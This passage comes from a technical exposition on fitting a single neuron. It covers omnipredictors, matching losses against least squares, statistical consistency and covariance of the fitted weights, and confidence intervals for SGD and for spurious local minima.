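OPT·exp(W² + W√(log(1/OPT)))

for inputs with Gaussian-like tails. When OPT is 0.0001, the exponential is about 57 for W = 1 but exceeds 10⁵⁶ for W = 10.

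### Omnipredictors

If the best activation is unknown, there is a different matching loss for every candidate. An omnipredictor is one function p(x) that does well on all of them. For each candidate σ, applying σ⁻¹ to p(x) must give a matching loss at most ε above that of the best weights with ‖w‖ ≤ W. Two properties are enough:

- **Multiaccuracy.** The errors y − p(x) have zero correlation with every input coordinate, so that E[y(w·x)] = E[p(x)(w·x)] for all w.
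- **Calibration.** Among inputs that receive the same prediction, the average label equals that prediction.

The matching loss depends on the label only through the term −yz. We can replace y by p(x) in this term without changing its average when z = w·x, by multiaccuracy, and when z is a function of p(x), by calibration. The average losses of w·x and σ⁻¹(p(x)) are therefore the same as if p(x) were the true average label at x. In that case σ⁻¹(p(x)) minimizes the loss at every x, so its average loss is no higher than that of w·x.

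A neuron that minimises its matching loss is already multiaccurate, because the gradient of that loss, the average of (σ(w·x) − y)x, is zero at the minimum. If the predictor is also calibrated, an unknown σ becomes manageable.

Gollakota and colleagues convert this guarantee into squared error. For labels between 0 and 1 and all increasing activations with slope at most 1, an omnipredictor's squared error is at most of order

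W√λ·√OPT + ε

where λ bounds the average of (u·x)² in every direction u, and OPT is the best error over all such activations and weights. The factor β/α is infinite for an activation with flat parts, so the proof adds a small multiple of z to the activation. A larger multiple reduces β/α but moves the activation further from σ, and the best compromise gives the square root. If the slope limit is b instead of 1, W becomes bW, because a steeper activation has the same effect as longer weights.

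Gollakota and colleagues adapt the parity construction to show that, for any fixed c > 0, no efficient statistical-query method can guarantee an error of order OPT^c with no dependence on W. Methods that achieve an error within a constant factor of OPT, such as the one by Wang and colleagues (2023), need further conditions on the inputs.

The first omnipredictors for this problem were complicated functions and needed at least about ε⁻¹⁰ examples. Hu, Tian and Yang (2024), in *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models*, obtain one from Isotron with about ε⁻⁴ examples, or ε⁻² if the slopes lie between two positive constants. They run Isotron for about 1/ε² iterations, keep the unit from each iteration, and combine the units' outputs in a final step that depends on the loss. For ε = 0.01, this means about 10,000 units. They argue that the matching losses are a better measure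 than squared error when the labels are arbitrary, because an efficient method can come within ε of the optimal matching loss, with no constant factor multiplying the optimum.

Hu and colleagues asked whether a single unit could be enough, and Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved that it is in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*. For any distribution of inputs with a finite average length and labels 0 or 1, there is one unit, with weights of length at most W and an increasing activation of slope at most β, that does at least as well as the best weights (ε = 0) on every matching loss whose activation has slope at most β. The proof uses the optimality conditions of a least-squares problem. For bounded inputs and suitably smooth losses, about 1/ε² examples are enough to find a unit within ε of this guarantee, whatever the dimension. However, their general learning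 method searches through a finite list of candidates, and they do not prove that it runs in polynomial time.

### When least squares is still the better choice

Least squares estimates the weights more accurately than the matching loss from the same data if a unit generated the labels and the noise has the same variance at every input. For a ReLU with standard Gaussian inputs and noise variance s², Zhu and colleagues' formula for the limiting covariance of the matching-loss estimate gives each weight a variance of 4s²/n. The standard formula for the least-squares minimum near v gives 2s²/n. The matching loss needs twice as many examples for the same accuracy because it also uses inputs on the flat side of the true unit, where the labels contain only noise. For a sigmoid whose weight vector has length 10, it needs about 4.3 times as many to estimate the components perpendicular to v equally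 well.

With 0/1 labels the ranking reverses, and in the same sigmoid example least squares needs about 1.2 times as many examples as cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the maximum-likelihood loss for such labels, whose variance, σ(1 − σ), is smallest where the unit is saturated.

The two losses can be combined by minimising the matching loss to get a starting point near v, then running gradient descent on the squared loss to recover the lost precision. For example, with noisy ReLU labels and well-spread inputs, Yehudai and Shamir's proof of convergence on the population loss covers any starting point closer to v than the origin is. With arbitrary labels, a final least-squares stage can also lower the squared error, though it may still end at a local minimum.

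In a larger network, the matching loss is convex in the last layer's weights but still non-convex in the weights of earlier layers, whose units have no labels of their own.

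## What do statistical guarantees say about the weights that training returns?

Classical statistics describes the weights ŵ with the lowest training loss. With enough examples, ŵ is close to the true weights v, and its errors are approximately Gaussian with a known covariance. Training returns the weights at which the algorithm stopped, which may be far from ŵ. The classical results also apply to the returned weights if they lie in the same valley as ŵ, but standard errors calculated at the returned weights cannot show whether they do.

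### When the global minimiser finds the true weights

Suppose the labels equal σ(v·x) plus independent noise with mean zero and variance s². In 1969 Robert Jennrich gave conditions under which ŵ converges to v as the number of examples n grows, which statisticians call consistency. The weights must range over a closed and bounded set. The other main condition, which *Recycled Least Squares Estimation in Nonlinear Regression* (2018) restates, concerns the average squared difference between the outputs of two units:

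D_n(w, w′) = (1/n) Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − σ(w′·xᵢ))²

As n grows, D_n must converge uniformly to a continuous function D, and D(w, v) must be zero only at w = v. The training loss then converges uniformly to ½D(w, v) + ½s², whose only minimiser is w = v. By a standard lemma, which *Second-Order Least Squares Method for Statistical Inference in Linear Models* (2026) also uses, the minimiser of the training loss then converges to v.

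In 1981 Jeff Wu replaced the condition on the limit of the average with a requirement that the sum n·D_n(w, v) grow without limit for every w other than v. The unit must also meet some growth and smoothness conditions. For a linear unit with one weight and the inputs 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the sum never exceeds 1.65(w − v)², so even infinitely many noisy examples do not determine v.

*Multiplicative Errors-in-Variables Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2026) checks Wu's conditions for a model equivalent to one unit with a logarithmic activation. The weighted sums stay between two positive limits, so the slope of the logarithm has a positive lower bound, and any two outputs differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between their weighted sums. Wu's conditions then hold if the inputs vary in every direction. The same argument works for a sigmoid whose weighted sums are bounded.

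Other activations need different conditions for v to be the only solution:

- For a ReLU, it is enough that the inputs on which the true unit is active vary in every direction.
- For an even activation such as the square, the data can determine v only up to its sign. A rule such as "the first weight is positive" selects v or −v, but it works badly if that weight is close to zero.

### The covariance, and what saturation does to it

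At ŵ the gradient of the training loss is zero. Near v, this gradient is approximately ∇L̂(v) + H(w − v), where H is the Hessian of the population loss at v. Setting it to zero gives

ŵ − v ≈ −H⁻¹∇L̂(v)

The gradient at v is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so it is approximately Gaussian with covariance U/n, where U is the covariance of the gradient on one example. The covariance of ŵ is therefore about H⁻¹UH⁻¹/n. For a correct model with constant noise variance, H = E[σ′(v·x)²xxᵀ] and U = s²H, so the covariance simplifies to

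(s²/n) · (E[σ′(v·x)²xxᵀ])⁻¹

For a linear unit with standard Gaussian inputs, each weight has variance s²/n. A sigmoid has a slope of at most ¼, so the variance is at least 16 times as large, and it increases as the unit saturates. The table gives the variance for these inputs as a multiple of s²/n.

| Length of v | Variance perpendicular to v | Variance along v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 42 |
| 5 | 77 | 1,590 |
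| 10 | 151 | 11,900 |

When v is long, the variance of ŵ along v grows like the cube of v's length, because only examples with v·x near zero carry information, and little of it concerns the length. The direction of v remains easy to estimate. The error perpendicular to v grows more slowly than v's length, so the angle between ŵ and v shrinks as v gets longer.

The Gaussian approximation can fail completely when saturation is extreme. If every input is 1 or −1, with v = 20 and s = 0.1, the formula gives a standard error of about 48,000 for a million examples. In about half of such data sets, the best constant fit to the labels lies outside the sigmoid's range, so no finite weight minimises the loss.

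The formula also fails for a quadratic unit with v = 0, where the slope is zero on every input. With one weight, the data determine w² to within about 1/√n, so the error in w is about n^(−1/4). In half of large samples, ŵ is exactly zero.

Standard proofs also require smoothness. *Robust Inference for Non-Linear Regression Models with Applications in Enzyme Kinetics* (2024), for example, assumes three continuous derivatives. A ReLU lacks these derivatives, but with Gaussian inputs its population loss is smooth near any non-zero v, so the formula still applies.

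### When the model is wrong

If no unit generated the labels, ŵ can still converge to the weights w\* that minimise the population loss, provided they are unique. Halbert White proved in 1981 that the errors are again approximately Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹UH⁻¹/n. Both matrices now have to allow for the misfit:

- H = E[(σ′(w\*·x)² + (σ(w\*·x) − y)σ″(w\*·x))xxᵀ]
- U = E[(σ(w\*·x) − y)²σ′(w\*·x)²xxᵀ]

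The simpler formula no longer applies, because U is not a multiple of H. Statisticians call H⁻¹UH⁻¹ the sandwich covariance. An interval calculated from it covers w\*, the best unit under squared loss, which need not be a true parameter.

### One step from a good start

It is possible to match the precision of ŵ without finding it. Start at weights w₀ close to v, replace the unit by its tangent at w₀ and solve the resulting linear least-squares problem. This is a Gauss–Newton step:

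w₁ = w₀ − (Σᵢ σ′(w₀·xᵢ)²xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ (σ(w₀·xᵢ) − yᵢ)σ′(w₀·xᵢ)xᵢ

For smooth activations, the tangent approximation has an error proportional to ‖w₀ − v‖². If the distance from w₀ to v is much smaller than n^(−1/4), this error is negligible compared with the unavoidable error of order 1/√n. For a fixed number of weights, w₁ then has the same limiting covariance as ŵ.

For an increasing activation, convex methods can provide the starting point w₀. Juditsky and Nemirovski's stochastic estimate is accurate enough, since its squared error is of order 1/n. For a ReLU, the step from w₀ is a linear regression on the examples where w₀·x is positive. With standard Gaussian inputs, the resulting estimate has half the variance of the matching-loss estimate.

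The starting weight has to be close to the true one. For a sigmoid unit with the single input 1, true weight 1 and no noise, a step from 0.8 lands at 0.992, and a step from 0.9 lands at 0.998. A step from −4 lands at 36, deep in the opposite flat region, because the slope at −4 is small and the tangent greatly underestimates how fast the output will rise.

### Small training gradients and the population loss

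Training usually stops where the gradient of the training loss is small. In *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018) show when a small gradient is enough for good predictions, whichever algorithm found the weights. They consider 0/1 labels whose average at x is σ(v·x), and weight vectors of length at most B.

Their argument first connects the population gradient to the population loss. Suppose the slope of σ lies between γ > 0 and Γ at every weighted sum that can occur. With p = w·x and q = v·x,

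∇L(w)·(w − v) = E[(σ(p) − σ(q))σ′(p)(p − q)] ≥ (γ/Γ)·E[(σ(p) − σ(q))²]

The average on the right is 2(L(w) − L(v)), and the left side is at most 2B‖∇L(w)‖. Therefore

L(w) − L(v) ≤ (ΓB/γ)·‖∇L(w)‖

Foster and colleagues prove that the training and population gradients differ by at most order 1/√n at all allowed weights simultaneously, regardless of the dimension d. Any weights with a training gradient of order 1/√n therefore have a population loss within order 1/√n of the minimum. If the inputs vary enough in every direction, a second version of the argument bounds this gap in loss by order d/n instead.

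Gradient descent does not automatically keep the length of the weight vector within B. Adding a suitable penalty on ‖w‖² solves this, since every stationary point of the penalised training loss then has a population loss within about 1/√n of the minimum.

The factor ΓB/γ depends heavily on saturation. For a sigmoid and inputs of length at most 1, it is 4.8 when B = 2 and about 2.4 billion when B = 20. GLMtron achieves the same 1/√n rate without requiring a lower limit on the slope, and Foster and colleagues do not know whether their analysis needs one.

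A ReLU causes a further problem because its gradient jumps. For the classification loss max(0, −y(w·x)), the gap between the empirical and population gradients can be of order √(d/n), so no dimension-free bound is possible in general. A dimension-free bound does exist if few inputs lie close to the boundary w·x = 0, but it can be weak. In one case the rate is n^(−1/12), which is 0.32 for a million training examples, ignoring constants.

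### Averaged SGD

The weights keep fluctuating at the end of an SGD run, and averaging them over the run removes most of this noise. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved in 1992 that, under suitable conditions, the average over N one-pass steps is approximately Gaussian around the minimum, with covariance H⁻¹UH⁻¹/N. The exact minimiser on the same N examples has the same covariance. The result holds for step sizes that shrink more slowly than 1/t and does not depend on their exact scale.

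Statisticians have several ways to turn this limit into a confidence interval. The batch-means method, for example, splits the run into blocks and uses the spread of the block averages. Most of the theory assumes strong convexity, which the squared loss of a sigmoid unit never satisfies over all weights. *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) makes this assumption. *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Blanchet, Glynn and Yang, 2026) does too, and its intervals remain valid when the gradients have infinite variance.

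Zhong, Kuffner and Lahiri (2023), in *Online Bootstrap Inference with Nonconvex Stochastic Gradient Descent Estimator*, allow several separate local minima. The limit they use holds for runs that converge to a given local minimum, provided that

- the loss has three continuous derivatives near the minimum and positive curvature in every direction there,
- the gradient noise varies in every direction, has slightly more than two finite moments and changes continuously with the weights,
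- the step sizes are proportional to t^(−α), with α between ½ and 1.

Zhong and colleagues estimate the covariance by running many perturbed copies of SGD alongside the original. All copies use the same examples, but each multiplies every gradient by its own random factor with mean 1 and variance 1. The resulting interval covers whichever local minimum the run converges to.

An interval of this kind is sometimes all a user needs. For a quadratic unit, the user can use either the minimum near v or the one near −v to test whether a particular weight is zero. Under the conditions of Mei and colleagues, the training loss has only one minimum in the allowed ball, so any method that converges within the ball reaches that minimum.

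With a fixed step size, the average of the weights may not approximate any minimum. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (2020) proves that, for losses that grow at least quadratically, the weights settle into a unique long-run distribution and their average has a Gaussian limit centred on that distribution's mean. This mean differs from the minimum by an amount that depends on the step size. For the activation |z|, the update treats w and −w symmetrically, so if the long-run distribution is unique, it must also be symmetric and have mean zero, whatever v is. The theorem does not cover the sigmoid, because its squared loss is bounded.

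### Recent intervals for non-convex training

Full-batch gradient descent allows confidence intervals even before it converges. Han and Xu (2024), in *Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization*, study settings where n is proportional to d, so that in general no method recovers v exactly. Each step reuses the same data, which biases the weights in a complicated way. Han and Xu correct for this by adding a weighted sum of all past gradients, with coefficients estimated from the data. Each corrected weight is then approximately b·vⱼ plus Gaussian noise, where b is the same for every j. Dividing by b gives an interval for vⱼ.

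The method works for losses with any number of local minima, but it has other conditions:

- The input coordinates are independent, with mean zero, equal variances and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- The starting weights do not depend on the data.
- The gradient changes at a bounded rate with both the trained and the true weighted sum. The sigmoid satisfies this if the noise is bounded, but the ReLU and the square do not.
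- The factor b is not close to zero, and the length of v is known or possible to estimate.

For an even activation and a start perpendicular to v, symmetry makes b zero, so the method fails where gradient descent also makes little progress. The error bounds also weaken quickly as the number of steps grows, and Han and Xu note that a general theory of this kind meets a barrier at about log d steps. They leave one-pass SGD in this regime as an open problem.

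*Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences* (2025) gives bounds for non-convex SGD that remain valid whenever the user stops. They bound the size of the gradients along the run, not the distance to v, so on a plateau the bound can be small even though the weights are useless. *Online Covariance Estimation for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) constructs intervals for parameters on curved spaces, such as the unit sphere. Its experiments concern principal component analysis on streaming data, not neurons.

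### Standard errors at the wrong minimum

Without conditions that rule out bad minima, a standard error describes the local minimum that training reached, not the target. The earlier two-example problem shows that this can mislead. In a large population version, half the examples have input 10 and average label 0.55, and the other half have input 0.7 and average label 0.25, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The table gives the sandwich formula's standard errors for a sigmoid unit trained on 1,000 examples.

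| | Spurious minimum | Global minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1.57 | 0.013 |
| Standard error | 0.034 | 0.0018 |
| 95% interval | −1.64 to −1.50 | 0.009 to 0.017 |
| Mean squared error on new examples | 0.161 | 0.042 |

The best weight is 46 standard errors from the spurious minimum, even though the interval there looks reasonable. More data would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the best weight.

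Averaged SGD has another problem here because the spurious valley is so flat. With a fixed step size of 0.1 and a start at w = −1, the averaged weight after 10,000 steps is still about 0.06 above the spurious minimum. That is more than five times the standard error that the formula gives for 10,000 examples.

### What restarts can detect

Random restarts can show that a loss has several minima, and if any restart reaches a lower training loss, the earlier solution was not the global minimiser. Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence that the solution is global. For example, 100 random starts have about a 5% chance of all missing a minimum that attracts 3% of starts. Minima that attract far fewer starts could easily exist undetected, and one of them could be the global minimum.

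Chen (2018), in *Statistical Inference with Local Optima*, calculates how this affects confidence intervals when the user keeps the best of M runs. Let q, which is unknown in practice, be the probability that one run reaches the global minimum. A nominal 95% interval covers the population's global minimum with probability at least about 0.95 − (1 − q)^M, assuming that all stationary points are well separated and have clear curvature. For the earlier random starts in the two-example problem, q is about 0.63, so the guaranteed coverage is 58% for one run, 90% for three and essentially 95% for ten. For the 20-dimensional version of the problem, even 100 runs give no useful guarantee.

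The bootstrap, which refits the unit to resampled data, has the same problem. Chen recommends starting every refit from the returned weights, to keep the refits in one valley and stop them from switching between equivalent solutions such as v and −v. The resulting interval has the same reduced coverage as the one from the formula.

A confidence set based on the training loss avoids the drop in coverage. If the model is correct and the noise is Gaussian, the set can include every w whose training loss is not significantly higher than that of the returned weights. This set contains v with at least the nominal probability, even after a single run, because it includes any lower-loss weights that training missed. But it may consist of many separate pieces, and finding them all is as hard as finding the global minimum.

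### Held-out error and a convex comparison

The error on held-out examples estimates the population loss of the returned weights, and the estimate is valid whether or not the loss is convex and however training went. It can reveal overfitting and useless solutions, such as those that do worse than a constant prediction. In the two-example population, always predicting 0.4 has a mean squared error of 0.0325, about a fifth of the error at the spurious minimum. Han and Xu can also estimate the error on new data at each training step without holding out examples, provided the unit is smooth and meets their conditions.

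Unless the noise level is known, held-out error does not show how much lower the loss could be. When inputs repeat, the spread of labels at the same input gives an estimate of the noise. At the spurious minimum, the unit outputs almost 0 at x = 10, where the labels cluster around 0.55, so noise cannot explain the error. But the global minimum also misses the labels at x = 0.7 by about 0.25, so an error too large to be noise can come from either a bad minimum or a wrong model. A low held-out error also does not show that the weights are right, since very different weights can predict equally well.

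For an increasing activation, the matching loss gives a more specific check. If a unit generated the labels, the minimisers of the matching loss and the squared loss should differ only by random error. For a ReLU with standard Gaussian inputs, the difference in each weight has a standard error of s√(2/n). A much larger difference means that least squares ended in a bad minimum or the model is wrong.

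To find out which, one can run gradient descent on the squared loss from the matching-loss solution. In the two-example problem, this leads to a weight of 0.013, where the training loss is far lower than at −1.57, so the original solution was a bad minimum. If the new run ends no lower, the question remains unanswered, because the two losses can give different weights even when least squares has found its best ones, as they do for the ReLU examples (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The check is unavailable for the square activation with symmetric inputs. A spectral initialization can replace it there, but only under assumptions about the inputs.
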